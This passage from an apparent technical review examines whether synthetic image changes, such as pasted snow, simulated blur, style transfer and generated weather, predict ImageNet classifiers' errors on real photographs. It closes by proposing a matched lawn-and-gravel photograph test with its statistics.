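Santurkar and colleagues tested their repair method on photographs of real snow. They used their pipeline to find ImageNet classes whose pictures often contain roads, and chose school buses, fire engines, racing cars, motor scooters, army tanks, traffic lights and car wheels. They searched Flickr for each class name followed by "on snow" and kept the pictures that clearly showed both the object and a snowy road. This left around 20 pictures per class, but only nine for traffic lights.

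They then repaired VGG16 with one synthetic example, the image of a police van in which they had covered the road with snow by hand. Police vans are not among the seven classes, so any improvement on those classes had to carry over from police vans.

They also avoided using the real photographs to choose settings, such as which layer to edit, because reserving some for this would have left too few for testing. Instead, they picked values that had worked well across the synthetic suite.

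Editing the model lowered the error rate on the real photographs in several classes, whereas fine-tuning on the same example brought no improvement. VGG16 therefore represents pasted snow and real snow similarly enough for a correction made with one to help with the other. Editing had also done better than fine-tuning on the synthetic suite, where it generalised to other classes and fine-tuning did not. With only two methods to rank, though, this agreement could easily be due to luck.

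The check does not show whether the suite correctly measures the size of the problem. Santurkar and colleagues had no photographs of the same vehicles on dry roads, so the errors may partly come from unusual angles, dim light or snow on the vehicles. They also did not compare each class's error rate on the real photographs with its accuracy drop on restyled roads. The example used in the repair had a pasted patch of snow, so style transfer influenced the result only through the choice of settings.

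The sample is also very small. In a class with 20 photographs, each one counts for 5 percentage points of accuracy. If a classifier is right on ten of them, the 95 percent interval for its true accuracy runs from 27 to 73 percent. If a repair then changes four answers, all from wrong to right, the evidence for that class is still weak, because four random changes would all go in the same direction one time in eight. Pooling all 130 or so photographs narrows the interval to about 9 points either way, but they show only seven kinds of object and all come from one website.

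The same photographs were also hard for the unrepaired vision transformers that Kim and Do tested later, but without the dry-road versions we don't know how much of the difficulty comes from the snow.

### Simulated and real blur

Blur is easier to study, because a program can blur a sharp photograph and people often take blurry ones by accident. Hendrycks and colleagues searched Flickr for ImageNet class names with the word "blurry" and collected 1,000 photographs from 100 classes. They compared each model's error on these photographs with its average error on the four kinds of simulated blur in ImageNet-C.

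The results below come from the appendix to *The Many Faces of Robustness*. AugMix trains classifiers on images modified by random combinations of simple changes, and DeepAugment trains them on images distorted by image-processing networks with altered weights.

| Model | Error on simulated blur (%) | Error on real blur (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 65 | 58.7 |
| Pre-trained on more classes | 59 | 54.8 |
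| Self-attention added | 62 | 56.5 |
| Trained against adversarial attacks | 74 | 71.6 |
| Trained with speckle noise | 62 | 56.9 |
| Trained on restyled pictures | 61 | 56.7 |
| AugMix | 54 | 54.4 |
| DeepAugment | 55 | 54.2 |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 45 | 51.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 58 | 54.3 |

The two columns have a correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. The model trained against adversarial attacks has by far the highest error on real blur, but it is not responsible for the correlation, which rises to 0.94 without it.

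However, the simulated blur exaggerates the improvements. Compared with the standard ResNet-50, the combination of AugMix and DeepAugment lowered the error by 20 points on simulated blur but by only 7 on real blur. Better general accuracy doesn't explain those 7 points, because the combined model did slightly worse than the standard one on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Several of the other models differ by less than 2 points on real blur, which is too little to rank them reliably with 1,000 photographs.

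Hendrycks and colleagues found a similar benefit with real changes of texture. They collected ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 pictures of ImageNet objects as paintings, toys, origami and other renditions. Training a ResNet-50 on restyled photographs lowered its error on this set from 63.9 to 58.5 percent, but raised its error on ordinary photographs of the same classes from 7.9 to 8.9 percent. The experiment used restyled pictures for training rather than as a benchmark, but it shows that they share some useful properties with real renditions.

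### Why other comparisons found little connection

In 2020, Taori and colleagues had reached a much less favourable conclusion. They measured models' effective robustness (accuracy beyond what accuracy on the standard test set predicts) on several sets of real photographs. The table shows how strongly effective robustness correlated with robustness to two kinds of synthetic change. It leaves out the standard models, which they used to estimate the predicted accuracy.

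| Real photographs | Correlation with corruptions | Correlation with adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2, the new test set by Recht and colleagues | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| Frames from ImageNet videos | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Frames from YouTube videos | 0.52 | 0.36 |

A correlation of 0.24 means robustness to corruptions accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation between models on ImageNetV2. For frames from ImageNet videos, it accounts for 37 percent. Taori and colleagues also included a version of ImageNet restyled with paintings, but no single synthetic test in their collection consistently predicted results on the real photographs.

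The synthetic changes in this comparison were mostly of a different kind from the real ones. ImageNetV2 was designed to resemble ImageNet, so we have no reason to expect its photographs to be especially noisy or blurry. ObjectNet varies the room, the viewpoint and the object's rotation. A model could therefore handle blur very well without being any more accurate on either dataset.

Results on ImageNetV2 also varied little. Among the more accurate models, the largest gain over the trend was about 2 percentage points. An accuracy measured on 10,000 photographs has a standard error of nearly half a point, so chance probably weakens the correlation somewhat.

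Robustness to brightness changes and to Gaussian blur each correlated more strongly with results on the new datasets than average robustness across all corruptions did. But models trained on brighter or blurrier pictures did not gain substantial effective robustness on those datasets. A synthetic test can therefore help predict which existing models will do well, even if it doesn't show developers how to improve them.

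*Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) builds on this difference between corruptions by proposing a method for selecting them. It reports that the selected corruptions predict natural robustness better than existing corruption benchmarks do. Such a selection can fit one set of test results by chance, so anyone who uses it should check it on real photographs that were not used to choose it.

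The findings of Hendrycks and colleagues are largely compatible with those of Taori and colleagues, although Hendrycks and colleagues present them as a contradiction. Performance on simulated blur predicted performance on real blur, but training on altered pictures helped little with French shop fronts, where none of the synthetic changes imitated the real one. For the 2021 suite, this suggests that accuracy on restyled roads might predict accuracy on real snowy roads, but probably not on unfamiliar viewpoints. Both papers tested models from 2020 or earlier, so their correlations may not hold for the strongest current models.

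### Stylised photographs and real paintings

A stylised photograph can look like a painting to people but affect a classifier differently from a real painting. Lin, van Zuijlen and colleagues, in *What Can Style Transfer and Paintings Do For Model Robustness?* (2021), trained versions of ResNet-18 on photographs alone, on photographs and stylised copies of them, or on photographs and real paintings. The style-transfer method had learned the styles of particular artists. The researchers tested the classifiers on corrupted photographs and on new, unaltered photographs from other sources, with different viewpoints and lighting.

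The table shows accuracy in percent. The first task was to name a material, and the second was to name an object.

| Training pictures | Materials, corrupted | Materials, new photographs | Objects, corrupted | Objects, new photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 54.73 | 41.33 | 76.16 | 82.57 |
| With stylised photographs | 62.67 | 34.54 | 87.27 | 77.43 |
| With paintings | 57.92 | 43.92 | 79.65 | 85.43 |

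Adding stylised photographs gave the best results on synthetically corrupted pictures and the worst on new photographs. A developer who chose a classifier by its accuracy on the corrupted pictures would have picked the wrong one for new photographs. The object test used only 350 new photographs, but the ranking was the same for both tasks.

Lin and colleagues suggest that stylised copies made the classifier fit the original photographs too closely, because each copy repeats the viewpoint and lighting of its original. Paintings add new scenes, and painters tend to depict the important parts of a scene carefully and simplify the rest, which may help a classifier ignore the background.

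Lin and colleagues also showed that style transfer leaves signals that people barely notice but a classifier can use. They removed the finest detail from the stylised training pictures, which still looked almost the same. Training on the unfiltered pictures had raised accuracy on noisy photographs of materials from 43.70 to 61.87 percent. Training on the filtered ones raised it to only 45.82 percent, so nearly nine tenths of the gain disappeared. On objects, the filter removed a little more than a third of the gain. Filtering the paintings lowered accuracy by only about 5 points on materials and not at all on objects.

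These results concern training, so they don't measure how much the tool's invisible traces affect a test. But they support the worry that training a classifier on stylised pictures to fix its failures could improve its score by teaching it to adapt to those traces. Even after the filtering, classifiers trained on stylised pictures did worse on new photographs than those trained only on photographs, so the traces don't fully explain why stylised training hurt performance on them.

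### Generated and real weather

Dünkel and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on generated and real pictures of bad weather, and it did much better on the generated ones. In the generated pictures, fog lowered its accuracy more than rain or snow did, which they say is because fog can hide the object.

They attribute part of the gap between generated and real weather to other differences in the real photographs, such as image quality, size and noise. One classifier's accuracy on unmatched photographs isn't enough to determine how much of the gap these differences explain, or whether tests on the generated pictures would rank several classifiers correctly.

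Some of the generated changes seem to resemble real ones. When Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on their generated pictures, its results on ImageNet-R improved by more than 10 percent. Like the earlier result with restyled photographs, this is indirect evidence, because pictures that are useful for training can still produce the wrong accuracy drop when used for testing.

### A test with matched real photographs

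A direct test needs real photographs in which the same object appears with and without the change. Grass is a good concept to start with, because a tester can move a croquet ball to another surface but can't order snow. For each scene, the tester would:

1. Photograph the object on a lawn.
2. Move it to gravel and photograph it again from the same distance, height and angle, in the same light.
3. Photograph it on a second lawn, to measure the effect of moving it.
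4. Restyle the grass in the first photograph with a picture of the same gravel.
5. Run the same classifiers on all four pictures.

For each classifier $m$ and class $c$, this gives a real drop and a synthetic drop:

$$R_{m,c}=\text{acc}_{\text{lawn}}-\text{acc}_{\text{real gravel}}\qquad S_{m,c}=\text{acc}_{\text{lawn}}-\text{acc}_{\text{restyled}}$$

The tester would then calculate the correlation between $R$ and $S$ in two ways. The correlation across classes, with the classifier fixed, shows whether the suite finds the classes for which the classifier relies on grass. If restyling the grass lowers accuracy on croquet balls but not on soccer balls, real gravel should do the same. The correlation across classifiers, with the class fixed, shows whether the suite can identify the model that will do best on real gravel. The classifiers should differ in design and training, and the comparison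 should account for their ordinary accuracy, as Taori and colleagues recommend.

Both drops use the same lawn accuracy as their baseline, which can create a false correlation. If the lawn photographs of one class happen to be easy, both of its drops will be larger, even if accuracy on restyled gravel is unrelated to accuracy on real gravel. The tester can avoid this by measuring the real drops on half of the scenes and the synthetic drops on the other half.

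Small samples have the opposite effect and make the correlation look weaker than it is. If the true drops vary between classes with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and each measured drop has a standard error of SE, then

$$r_{\text{observed}}\approx r_{\text{true}}\times\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\text{SE}^2}$$

With 50 scenes in each half, the measured drop in accuracy has a standard error of 5.7 points for a classifier that loses ten correct answers and gains none. If $\sigma$ is 10 points, a true correlation of 0.9 would be measured as about 0.68. With ten classes, the 95 percent interval around that value would run from about 0.1 to 0.9, too wide to distinguish a weak correlation from a strong one. With 30 classes, it would narrow to about 0.4 to 0.8.

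Thirty classes with 100 scenes each would require 9,000 real photographs. ObjectNet's workers took about a minute and a half per picture. At that rate, the photographs would take 225 hours and cost roughly $2,250 in wages. Moving the objects and finding suitable lawns would add to that, but a research group could easily afford the test.

A high correlation would not show that the suite gets the size of the drops right. For example, simulated blur ranked models fairly well but exaggerated the largest improvement almost threefold. The tester should therefore also compare the average drop on real photographs, minus the effect of moving the object, with the average drop on synthetic images, minus the effect of a control edit.

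If the synthetic failures carry over to real photographs, the classifier should also fail on the same scenes in both. Suppose it classifies 100 lawn photographs correctly, but gets 25 wrong when the lawn is restyled as gravel and 20 wrong when the same scenes are photographed with real gravel. If the failures were unrelated, about five scenes would be in both groups. If 15 are, most of the synthetic failures also occur with real gravel.

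For snowy roads, the tester could fix a camera in place and photograph parked vehicles on an overcast dry day and again after snowfall. After the snowfall, the tester could photograph each vehicle with the snow still on it and again after brushing it off, to separate the effect of the snowy road from the effect of snow on the vehicle. The picture of the brushed-off vehicle is the right comparison for the 2021 suite, which changes only the road. The picture of the snow-covered vehicle would show how much harder a real winter scene is.
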